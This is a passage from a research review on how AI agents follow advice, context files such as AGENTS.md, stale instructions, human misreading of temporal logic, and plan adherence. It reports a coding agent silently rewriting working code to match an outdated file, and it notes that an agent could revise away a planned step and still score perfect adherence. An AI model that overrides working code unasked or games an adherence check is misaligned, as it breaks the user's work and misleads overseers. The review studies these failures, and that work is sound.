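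On all four simulated websites, GPT-4o did better with each of five kinds of flawed guidance than with no guidance. On the Reddit site, it completed 87% of tasks with correct guidance, 37% when the guidance skipped steps and 11% with no guidance. In a separate test on that site, guidance with half its steps missing was sometimes worse than no guidance.

These results can be consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. A coding model already has a workable way to fix bugs, which a poor plan can displace. An agent in an unfamiliar village has little useful knowledge to displace, and directions with one wrong turn still include several correct ones.

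In Fu and colleagues' tests, agents sometimes failed to distinguish the advice from the goal. In a cooking task, the guidance told an agent to harvest corn at the farm, but the corn there was not ripe. The agent then found corn in the store but decided not to buy it, because the guidance said that corn came from the farm, and went on to prepare the dish without it. The goal was to make the dish, but the agent treated the place named in the guidance as a requirement.

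Warning agents that their guidance might be flawed does not reliably help. Fu and colleagues gave some agents such a warning, along with an example of recovery. Success rose from 48% to 60% when ingredients had disappeared from storage in the cooking task, but fell from 22% to 16% when directions gave the wrong number of steps. Success with correct cooking guidance also fell, from 65% to 58%, because agents began to doubt good instructions.

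People who report bugs often add their own theory of the cause, and *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that a mistaken theory frequently misleads coding agents. *XYEval* (2026), subtitled "Agents say yes to bad advice", tests this by adding plausible but misleading directions to SWE-bench issues. An agent that follows these directions should produce a fix that fails at least some of the tests. The person still wants the bug fixed, so an agent that follows the directions serves that goal less faithfully.

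Liu and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both used models weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, which may follow good plans more reliably and notice more errors. Errors in a plan can also be hard to notice. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) describes eight-step workflows in which the fifth step introduces a plausible mistake, such as the wrong recipient for a message. Later steps carry the mistake forward and then run checks that don't detect it. To catch it, an agent has to go back to the original request.

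## Standing instruction files for coding agents

A plan in a prompt usually covers one kind of task. A coding agent's context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, applies to every task in a *repository*, the files that hold a project's code. Like the plans that Liu and colleagues tested, it is only advice. But the people who write it don't know in advance what the tasks will be, and it continues to apply as the code changes.

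### What the files contain and how agents load them

The AGENTS.md format has no required sections, as Kearns (2026) explains in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*. In one example there, the developers of Kubo tell agents to build the program with `make build` instead of the usual `go build`, because only `make build` supplies certain required settings. This instruction adds to general programming knowledge, since an experienced programmer could easily pick the wrong command.

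Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories. The median length was between 336 and 535 words, depending on the coding tool. They classified a sample of 332 files by hand:

| Topic | Share of files |
|---|---|
| testing | 75.9% |
| implementation details, such as code style | 70.8% |
| architecture | 68.1% |
| development process | 65.1% |
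| building and running the program | 63.0% |
| security | 14.8% |
| performance | 14.5% |
| user interface | 8.7% |

The files mix rules with descriptions. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 98.2% of projects with agent instructions include at least one rule. On average, 52.6% of a project's statements are rules, 29.8% are descriptions, and 17.6% are references such as commands and pointers to other documents. The difference between rules and descriptions matters because a description can become false when the code changes.

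Coding agents load these files automatically. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, describe how two popular tools do this. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md near the start of the model's context and prefaces it with a statement that these instructions override the model's default behaviour. Codex CLI puts AGENTS.md in a similar position without the emphatic preface. The model sees the project's code only later, when the agent opens a file.

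A large project can have several context files in different folders. Under the official guidance Kearns describes, the file closest to the code being edited takes precedence, and a direct request from the user overrides them all, but tools may combine the files differently. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) also notes that the format has no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed the rules, so a team without separate checks may never notice a missed instruction.

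### Three experiments

The largest of the three main studies is by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which come from well-known Python projects without context files, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. They call the new set CTXBENCH. Each agent tried each task once with no file and once with a file that a model had written using the tool's recommended command. On CTXBENCH, it also tried each task with the developers' own file. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

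| Tasks and context file | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, none | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 |
| SWE-bench Lite, model-written | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 |
| CTXBENCH, none | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 |
| CTXBENCH, model-written | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 |
| CTXBENCH, developer-written | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 |

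Neither type of file made a statistically significant difference compared with no file. On CTXBENCH, success fell by about 2 percentage points on average with model-written files and rose by 2.4 with developer-written ones. The gap of about 4 points between the two types was significant (p = 0.038), but it was one of four comparisons, so the evidence is modest.

The effect on cost was much clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and developer-written files raised it by about 19%. Agents with a file ran more tests and searched and read more of the repository. Most model-written files included an overview of the repository, but agents with a file did not reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

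Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that model-written files mostly repeated what the agents could read elsewhere. To test this, they had the models write the files, then deleted all other documentation from the CTXBENCH repositories and ran the three agents other than Claude Code. Model-written files now improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than developer-written ones. The files probably preserved some of the deleted documentation, since the models wrote them before the deletion. This may explain why some developers report good results, since many small projects have little documentation.

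Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, used fewer tasks but ran each one three times. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 plus two more from those projects. The agents worked under three conditions: no context, the whole context file in the prompt, or a set of reference pages to open when needed. Across the 288 valid runs, Claude Code passed 53% of the time without context and 56% with either the file or the reference pages. Codex passed 59% of the time without context, 57% with the file and 53% with the reference pages.

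None of these differences is statistically significant, but the study could have missed a substantial effect. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. Most tasks were also so easy or so hard for an agent that it always passed or always failed.

In one near miss that Khatri examined, the task required a program to renew its login credentials before they expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. In another, the agent knew the relevant rule but connected the check incorrectly. These were errors of design and execution, which a page of project conventions would probably not have prevented. When Khatri reran two of the near misses with the context file added, neither agent went from consistent failure to success.

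Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, measured speed and the number of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 changes from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md file. Each change involved at most 100 lines in at most five files.

| Median per task | Without file | With file | Change |
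|---|---|---|---|
| time in seconds | 98.6 | 70.3 | −28.6% |
| output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −16.6% |
| total tokens | 223,707 | 226,582 | +1.3% |

The reductions in time and output tokens were statistically significant. Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the code was correct, but they inspected 50 results to check that the agents had not given up early.

### Why the results seem to disagree

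The studies do not conflict on correctness. Khatri looked for a change and found none, as did Gloaguen and colleagues, while Lulla and colleagues did not measure it.

The two studies disagree about efficiency partly because they measured it differently. Gloaguen and colleagues counted steps and the total cost of a run, while Lulla and colleagues found savings in time and output tokens but almost no change in median total token use.

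Differences between agent families cannot be the main reason the earlier studies reached different results. Khatri suggests that they may be the reason, and describes Gloaguen and colleagues' study as a test of Claude agents. But two of that study's four agents were Codex, and one of those ran GPT-5.2, a close relative of the model that Lulla and colleagues used. That agent's average cost per CTXBENCH task rose from $0.38 to $0.54 with developer-written files.

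A better explanation is that agents follow the instructions in the files, and those instructions can add work or save it. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the sections on testing from model-written files, GPT-5.2's average cost on CTXBENCH fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success. One of the files in Khatri's study included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without that file and 2.4 times with it, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. That comparison covers only five tasks and Khatri found it after the fact, but it shows how a single line could save time.

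The sample file in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) likewise includes an instruction to prefer single tests to the whole suite. A study could easily find savings if its files contain many such lines, or the opposite if they demand thorough testing. Lulla and colleagues also chose only small tasks, which may need less exploration. No study has yet varied the instructions and task size separately, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

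### Conventions that tests miss

Gloaguen and colleagues found strong signs that agents follow the instructions in context files. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of this gap may reflect differences in which projects use uv. But on the same tasks, agents used such tools more when the file was present, so the files did change their behaviour.

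As with the skipped checks in Schabert and Peters' study, testing only the result doesn't measure whether an agent follows its team's conventions. An agent that fixes a bug and uses uv, as its team wants, gets the same score as one that fixes the bug another way. Goal fidelity can therefore improve while the success rate stays flat, and researchers have to score adherence to the conventions to detect the improvement.

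Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, used a language model to extract 823 mandatory rules from the documentation of 12 open-source projects and turn each into a small program that checks compliance. For example, SymPy limits the first line of a commit message (the note attached to a saved change) to 71 characters, so the checker for that rule measures the first line of every commit message the agent wrote. Some checkers inspect the finished work, and others inspect the record of what the agent did, for example to see whether it ran the tests before committing.

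Four models, each in two scaffolds, attempted 500 tasks under two conditions. In one, the prompt told the agent where to find the project's documentation and asked it to look there first. In the other, it told the agent to read a local file that listed all the rules. The table averages the four models:

| Scaffold and condition | Applicable rules followed | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, location of the documents | 55.7% | 81.7% |
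| mini-SWE-agent, list of rules | 64.4% | 81.4% |
| OpenHands, location of the documents | 58.2% | 83.9% |
| OpenHands, list of rules | 67.0% | 83.1% |

The list improved compliance by almost 9 percentage points, while the share of issues resolved hardly changed. An ordinary coding benchmark would miss this improvement. It is also a conservative estimate of what written rules contribute, because agents in the comparison condition could have read the same rules in the documentation, though they tried to open it in only 28.9% of runs and obtained any of its text in 12.6%.

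The gains were largest where a project's rules were arbitrary. Compliance with rules about commits rose from about 60% to 87% in mini-SWE-agent, while compliance with rules about programming style barely changed from 84%, presumably because models already write in the usual style. Django's developers require an issue number in commit messages and Flask's prohibit one, so no default can satisfy both, and someone has to tell the agent which rule applies.

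Even with the list, agents broke about a third of the applicable rules. They did worst on rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing which AI tools they had used, and followed 27% to 31% of those. The near-perfect use of uv was for an easier task, because it only required running a named command, whereas an agent in this study had to satisfy about 23 rules in a typical run.

The exact figures depend on the checkers. Two software engineers reviewed a sample of 150 checkers and accepted 87%, so some recorded violations may be mistakes. Following a written rule serves the team's goal only if the team still wants the rule. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar benchmark, with 121 tasks that score whether code follows a project's norms separately from whether it works.

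### Requirements nobody wrote down

A context file can't state every requirement. When it leaves one out, several behaviours fit the instructions, and the model's training largely determines which of them the user gets.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models guess such requirements correctly. It used three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), with 20 plausible requirements for each, such as warning travellers about the weather. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20, and automatic checks measured how often the outputs met all of them.

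Models met a requirement 22.6% less often, on average, when the prompt left it out. In 41.1% of cases, though, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They guessed format requirements in 70.7% of cases, but requirements that apply only in certain circumstances in just 22.9%. This is a problem for people writing instructions, because they are also most likely to forget these exceptional cases.

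Correct guesses were also fragile:

- *When the prompt changed:* results for unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as results for stated ones.
- *When the model changed:* success fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim.

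A team that switches to a newer model may therefore lose behaviour that it took for granted and never wrote down. Security is a likely example, since only about one context file in seven mentions it.

Writing down every requirement is only a partial remedy, because models meet each one less often when many are stated together. Models met a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average. When 19 were stated together, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 79.7% of the time. If failures were independent, a model would meet all 19 requirements in 78% of its answers at a rate of 98.7% per requirement, but in only 5% at a rate of 85.0%.

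Some of the requirements conflicted, but many of those that models met less often had no obvious conflict with the others. For instance, GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples. These models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists. But Truong and colleagues' results, from models released as recently as July 2026, suggest the difficulty persists.

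Yang and colleagues had more success with a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state. For Llama 3.3 70B, it improved accuracy on the full set by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, mostly by dropping requirements that the model tended to meet anyway. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly advise developers, in the conference abstract of their study, to describe only minimal requirements in context files.

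Short files rely more on the model's defaults, which can change with the next update. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the full list of requirements outside the prompt and testing all of them whenever the model or the prompt changes. The prompt can then stay short without the team losing track of its requirements.

### Outdated files

Teams add to context files more readily than they prune them. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers had revised 59% to 67% of the files at least once, depending on the tool, but a typical revision deleted fewer than 15 words. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after they were added.

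*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports that Treude and Baltes found references to code that no longer existed in 23.0% of 356 repositories. That figure probably understates the problem, because a program that looks for missing names can't detect an outdated convention.

In one project described in *Codified Context* (2026), the developers had replaced some data fields, but a specification for the combat system still named the old ones. An agent followed the specification and connected the damage calculations to obsolete code. The result looked correct, and the mistake appeared only in testing.

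Xu and Wu studied this kind of conflict in a controlled experiment. They built 40 small Python projects in which the context file required one convention and all the existing code used another. In one project, the file required `print` for reporting messages, while the code used Python's logging system. The agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol, had to add a feature. In half of the 320 runs, the user's personal instruction file included an extra sentence instructing the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation, and to report every such conflict.

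| Measure | Claude Code, no extra sentence | Claude Code, extra sentence | Codex CLI, no extra sentence | Codex CLI, extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| runs that passed the tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

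Without the extra sentence, 90.1% of choices matched the outdated file. Claude Code almost always reported the conflict but usually followed the file. Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict, and in a quarter of its runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this behaviour to a safety measure. Developers train models to give instructions priority over text that arrives through tools, so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. The context file arrives as an instruction and the code arrives through a tool, so the model gives an outdated line in the file priority over the code it once described. The effect of the extra sentence supports this explanation, since the sentence changed only which source had priority.

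However, the sentence is not a safe rule for every project. Xu and Wu designed all 40 so that the file was out of date. A team that has just decided to replace `print` with logging might update the file first and the code over the following month. During that month the file is right, and an agent with the extra sentence would keep writing `print`. As with AdvisoRL, the conflict alone doesn't show which source is wrong.

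The request to report disagreements is useful in both situations. When asked, both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs, so the team can decide which source is out of date and correct it.

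## Whether people can check the advice and the agent that follows it

When a coding agent reports that its instructions conflict with the code, someone still has to read both correctly to decide which is out of date. Researchers often argue that structured advice makes this kind of checking easier, because a person can read an automaton, a formula or a plan but not the weights of a neural network. This argument holds only if people understand what the advice means, the learned machine or program conforms to it, and the agent does what its plan describes.

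Few researchers have tested whether people understand such advice. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented formal specifications as something people can interpret. None included an experiment in which anyone but the authors tried to interpret a specification.

### Writing and reading temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the work behind *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them saw a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The researchers tested three skills: translating a formula into English, translating an English sentence into a formula, and deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula.

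In the first round, in spring 2020, 90 students in a logic course wrote and answered questions for one another, which showed the researchers where people disagreed. Three later rounds used the most revealing questions, mostly about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light:

| Round | Participants | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| spring 2021 | 57 students | 23% | 47% |
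| summer 2021 | 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 15% | 28% |
| spring 2022 | 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Every group made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them, and a person who gives advice has to write them.

One question asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state, but not necessarily the first. A correct answer is ¬red U (red ∧ ◯□¬red), which keeps the light off until a state where it is on, and off in every state after that. The formula ◇(red ∧ ◯□¬red), "eventually red, and never red after that", is wrong because it guarantees only that there is a last red state. It is true even if the light goes on, off, on again and then off for good. Twelve students in the 2021 round, three in the 2022 round and two researchers in formal methods made this mistake. If the task were to charge a customer exactly once, the wrong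 formula would let an agent charge the customer any number of times, provided that it eventually stopped.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out □, "always". Suppose someone wants the agent in the office world to stay off g once it has been to b. The correct formula is □(b → □¬g). Without the inner □, it becomes □(b → ¬g), which only forbids the agent from being on b and g at the same time. Since b and g are different cells, this formula rules out no possible run.

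Half of the errors that Greenman and colleagues labelled in the 2021 writing questions were formulas that demanded too little, including those with mistakes about an implied □. This is a problem for methods such as AdvisoRL, whose rewards can reveal when advice is too strict but not when it is too weak.

Students also had trouble with "until". The formula ¬c U b requires the agent to reach b at some point and not to go to c before then. It is easy to read it as only "don't go to c before b", which an agent could obey by never leaving its starting cell. About half the students in the 2021 round and 9 of the 11 in 2022 overlooked the requirement to reach b. *Eventually, Understanding*, a 2026 talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, describes another misreading, in which the first condition must stop holding when the second begins. Under that reading, their example "no cookie until the homework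 is done" would require a child to eat a cookie as soon as the homework was finished.

The students all came from one university, and participants answered without a solver to test their formulas. A solver would catch some mistakes, but Greenman and colleagues point out that a system and its formula can be wrong in the same way. A program that checked the flashing red light against the tempting formula would find no violation, because the light does satisfy that formula.

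### Judging whether a specification is enough

Siu and colleagues gave people a harder and more realistic task. They used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical limits and time windows to LTL. Each participant saw a starting position in a grid game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan could meet it and still lose, or no plan could meet it.

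The 62 participants each judged 30 cases. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the cases in the full set were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, although participants preferred the text, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle. Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly (a rank correlation of 0.28), and the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The other 49 were slightly less confident when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to be a useful warning.

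Participants usually recognised valid specifications but failed to notice when a specification allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For example, the specification might be "reach the flag, then return home" on a board where an opponent blocks the shortest route. A reader can easily imagine a player walking around the opponent. But unless the specification rules out being caught, a plan that runs straight into the opponent may also reach the flag and then meet the requirement to return home only formally. Partial advice permits many behaviours by design, so its readers are probably especially prone to this mistake.

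The experiment was limited because the game was new to everyone, the stakes were small, and experts in formal methods rarely validate specifications by hand. But Siu and colleagues found a similar bias when they reanalysed the LTL data from *Little Tricky Logic*. People recognised traces that satisfied a formula more reliably than traces that broke it. Overall accuracy was higher in that data, perhaps partly because each question had two possible answers instead of three. Judging one trace is also easier than judging every plan a specification allows.

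### Training, examples and better notation

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether practice helps people validate STL specifications. It compared three groups: one without active learning, one with it, and one with active learning and feedback. Accuracy averaged 65%, which was higher than in the earlier study, but the groups did not differ significantly, so the higher average can't be attributed to the training.

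A more targeted approach starts from the known mistakes. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, describe a free online tutor that builds wrong answers by altering a correct formula in the ways people typically get it wrong. For "whenever the engine is on, the headlight will be on then or later", the correct formula is □(engine → ◇headlight). The wrong options include:

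- engine → ◇headlight, which applies only if the engine is on at the start;
- □(engine → headlight), which requires the headlight to be on at the same time as the engine;
- ◇(engine → headlight), which is true if the engine is ever off.

A user who picks a wrong answer sees a trace that shows why it is wrong, and can step through a trace to see which parts of a formula hold at each moment. After five wrong answers, the tutor also explains the user's most likely misconception. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. Mistakes about an implied □ were again the most common. Prasad and colleagues don't report whether users improved, and the error rate isn't comparable with the earlier 47%, because choosing a formula is easier than writing one.

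The tutor was made for teaching, but the same technique could help someone write new advice. A program can check whether two LTL formulas mean the same thing and, if they don't, produce a trace that satisfies only one of them. It could alter a person's draft in the usual ways and ask about traces that satisfy one version but not another. Someone who wrote □(b → ¬g) might then see a run that passes b and later crosses g, with the question "Should this count as a success?", and would only have to judge that run instead of every possible run.

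Better notation can prevent some errors. In Electrum, the language that Greenman and colleagues' students used in 2021, "after" meant "in the next state", and the software inserted "and" between neighbouring terms without warning. Students who wrote "always (red after not red)" therefore got a grammatical formula that no trace can satisfy. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator for the next course, which seemed to help, and the board that oversees the related Alloy language agreed to a change that makes this mistake produce an error message.

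People can also teach a robot a task without using the formula. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), 27 people interactively taught a robot to set a table. All succeeded, and the robot never set the table incorrectly in the test runs. Its final beliefs about the task had a median similarity of 0.83 to the true formula, where 1 is a perfect match. The robot therefore behaved correctly without having identified the task exactly, and the difference could matter in situations that the tests did not include.

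### What a program can check

Once the advice is in the right form, a program can do much of the remaining work. The simplest check is to run the advice DFA on the labels from one episode and see whether it accepts them.

How soon a monitor can report a violation depends on the advice. It can report a violation of □¬g as soon as the agent steps on g, but it can't report a violation of ◇b until the episode ends, because until then the agent might still reach b.

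*SafeManip* (2026) applies such monitors to robot arms. In recordings of people successfully operating robots on one set of tasks, the monitors reported violations in 0.73% of instances, compared with 6.6% for trained policies. A human reviewer agreed with all 81 violations reported in two collections of recordings and with the 19 spot-checked passes. This is good evidence that the monitors raise few false alarms, but weaker evidence that they miss few violations. If 10% of the passes were wrong, 19 random spot-checks would still find no errors about 14% of the time.

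A program can also check a learned reward machine against every possible sequence of labels at once. AdvisoRL does this with a side-by-side comparison during its search for a machine, and the same comparison works just as well on a finished machine from any source.

The office machine has four states and "b must occur" has two, which makes eight pairs of states. Only four are reachable:

| Machine state | Advice state | Positive reward possible? |
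|---|---|---|
| q0 | b has not occurred | no |
| q1 | b has occurred | no |
| q2 | b has occurred | yes, 100 on c |
| q3 | b has occurred | no |

The only positive reward comes after b, so the machine is consistent with the advice. If the advice were "a must occur" instead, the program would reach q2 through b and d before the DFA had read a. It would then find that c gives a reward of 100 and return b, d, c as a counterexample.

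A verifier can do a similar check on programs written from a sketch if there is a separate specification, though it may cover only inputs up to a certain size. A learned policy is harder to check. In a small environment with known rules, a program can combine the policy's possible moves with the DFA and look for a run that breaks the advice. If the policy is a neural network acting in an environment that nobody has modelled, a person may have only recorded runs to check, and finding no violations in them doesn't rule out one in the next run.

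Even a complete proof that an agent follows partial advice can leave much of its behaviour undetermined. The office has seven labels, so there are 7³ = 343 sequences of three labels. 6³ = 216 of them lack b, which leaves 127 that satisfy "b must occur". Only one of the 127 is the intended sequence b, d, c. An agent that visits only b, three times, also passes the check.

The advice has no labels for some other behaviour. If the agent knocks over a vase on its way to b and there is no label for broken vases, its trace is the same as a careful agent's, so no formula over the existing labels can distinguish the two. A new label with a reliable detector would solve the problem, but someone would first have to anticipate that the agent might break a vase.

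### Plans that agents write for themselves

A language-model agent can write its own plan before it acts, which gives a person something to read in advance. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* examines whether the agent then carries it out. Its researchers, Oota, Herrera and colleagues, distinguish four planning modes:

- *Predefined:* the agent writes a complete list of steps and does not change it.
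- *Sequential:* the agent takes one step at a time and revises the rest of the plan as it learns more.
- *Hierarchical:* the agent divides the task into subgoals and each subgoal into smaller tasks.
- *Search:* the agent writes several competing plans, tries each from a fresh start and lets a model judge which attempt went best.

They tested three models on household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld), two collections of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and the software issues in SWE-bench Verified. In one condition, the agent wrote a plan and then worked through an ordinary loop of acting and observing, with the plan in its context. A program counted the plan as kept if every step it could check appeared in the right order, with any number of extra actions in between. The table shows the percentage of runs that kept the plan:

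| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

By this measure, a person who assumed the agent had followed the plan would be wrong more than half the time on three of the four benchmarks.

Agents followed longer plans in full less often. On ALFWorld, they followed between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, between 5% and 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some of this decline is expected, because longer plans have more steps to miss and missing any one counts as failure. An agent that carries out each step with probability 0.8 completes 33% of five-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans. That roughly matches DeepSeek-V4's results, but the decline was much steeper for the other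 two models.

The measure is uncertain, since two people who independently judged 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71. Their kappa score, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other, with scores of 0.31 and 0.34.

In one published run, the plan was to put one pillow on the sofa and then fetch a second. The agent tried to take both pillows from an armchair before going to the sofa, and later went back to the armchair for the second one. The planned steps appear in order among its actions, but a person could reasonably say that it began with a different plan.

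### Enforcing a plan

In another condition, a separate program controlled the work according to the chosen mode, so the agent could not simply ignore the structure. It could still run out of time before it finished. Oota and colleagues therefore measured *adherence*, the share of planned steps that the agent completed, and the share of runs in which it completed the full plan. They tried to count only steps that were still needed, not those that had become redundant or obsolete. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4:

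| Benchmark and mode | Adherence | Full plan completed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, predefined | 87% | 58.7% | 55.6% |
| ALFWorld, sequential | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |
| ALFWorld, hierarchical | 81% | 37.1% | 84.0% |
| ALFWorld, search | 99.6% | 98.5% | 91.8% |
| SWE-bench, predefined | 30% | 1.0% | 37.2% |
| SWE-bench, sequential | 100% | 100% | 39.5% |
| SWE-bench, hierarchical | 16% | 0.5% | 44.2% |
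| SWE-bench, search | 93% | 83.0% | 40.0% |

Enforcing the plan generally improved success. With the plan only in its context, the same model solved 48% of ALFWorld tasks and 36% of SWE-bench issues. The comparison isn't entirely even, because search makes several attempts at each task and the hierarchical mode calls the model more often. But extra attempts alone don't explain why search solved 92% of ALFWorld tasks, since three ordinary attempts without a plan, with the same kind of judge choosing among them, solved 53%.

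Adherence to the plan was a poor guide to success. On SWE-bench, the hierarchical mode resolved the most issues (44%), although the agent completed only 0.5% of its plans, which averaged about 14 steps. Either many steps counted as necessary were not, or the scoring missed work that the agent had done. The sequential mode's perfect adherence scores are no more informative, because an agent that may revise the remaining steps as it goes can always end with a completed plan.

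Reading the plan beforehand didn't help much in predicting success either. Another language model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 for quality, without seeing what happened next. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 in the condition with the lowest success rate and 2.53 in the one with the highest. Within each condition, the correlation between a plan's score and success was at most 0.19. A person might judge plans better than this model did, but a sensible-looking plan is weak evidence that the agent will succeed.

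### When a departure is a fault

In one plan from the same study, the agent goes to the countertop, takes the mug, goes to the sink, cleans the mug, and puts it in the coffee machine. If the agent sees the mug in the sink on its way, it can sensibly skip the countertop. If it skips the cleaning, it puts a dirty mug in the coffee machine. Both runs omit one planned step, so a simple count of completed steps would give them the same score.

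A departure from the advice is a fault if the goal still depends on the missing step, or if the person wanted the step for its own sake, as with the identity checks in Schabert and Peters' business procedures. A departure is sensible if new information has made the step unnecessary or impossible and nobody required it for another reason.

Oota and colleagues' instructions to their scoring model reflect part of this distinction. If the agent explicitly revises its plan, the model should judge it by the new plan and not penalise it for abandoning the old one. An explicit revision is also more useful than a silent departure to a person checking the agent, especially if the agent records the observation that made the change necessary.

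But if an agent can revise any part of its plan, it can make anything it does count as following the plan. It could delete "clean the mug", put the dirty mug in the machine and still get a perfect score for adherence. A person can prevent this by naming the steps that the agent may not revise. If each of those steps has a reliable label, a program can check for them in every run, whatever the agent wrote in its plan.
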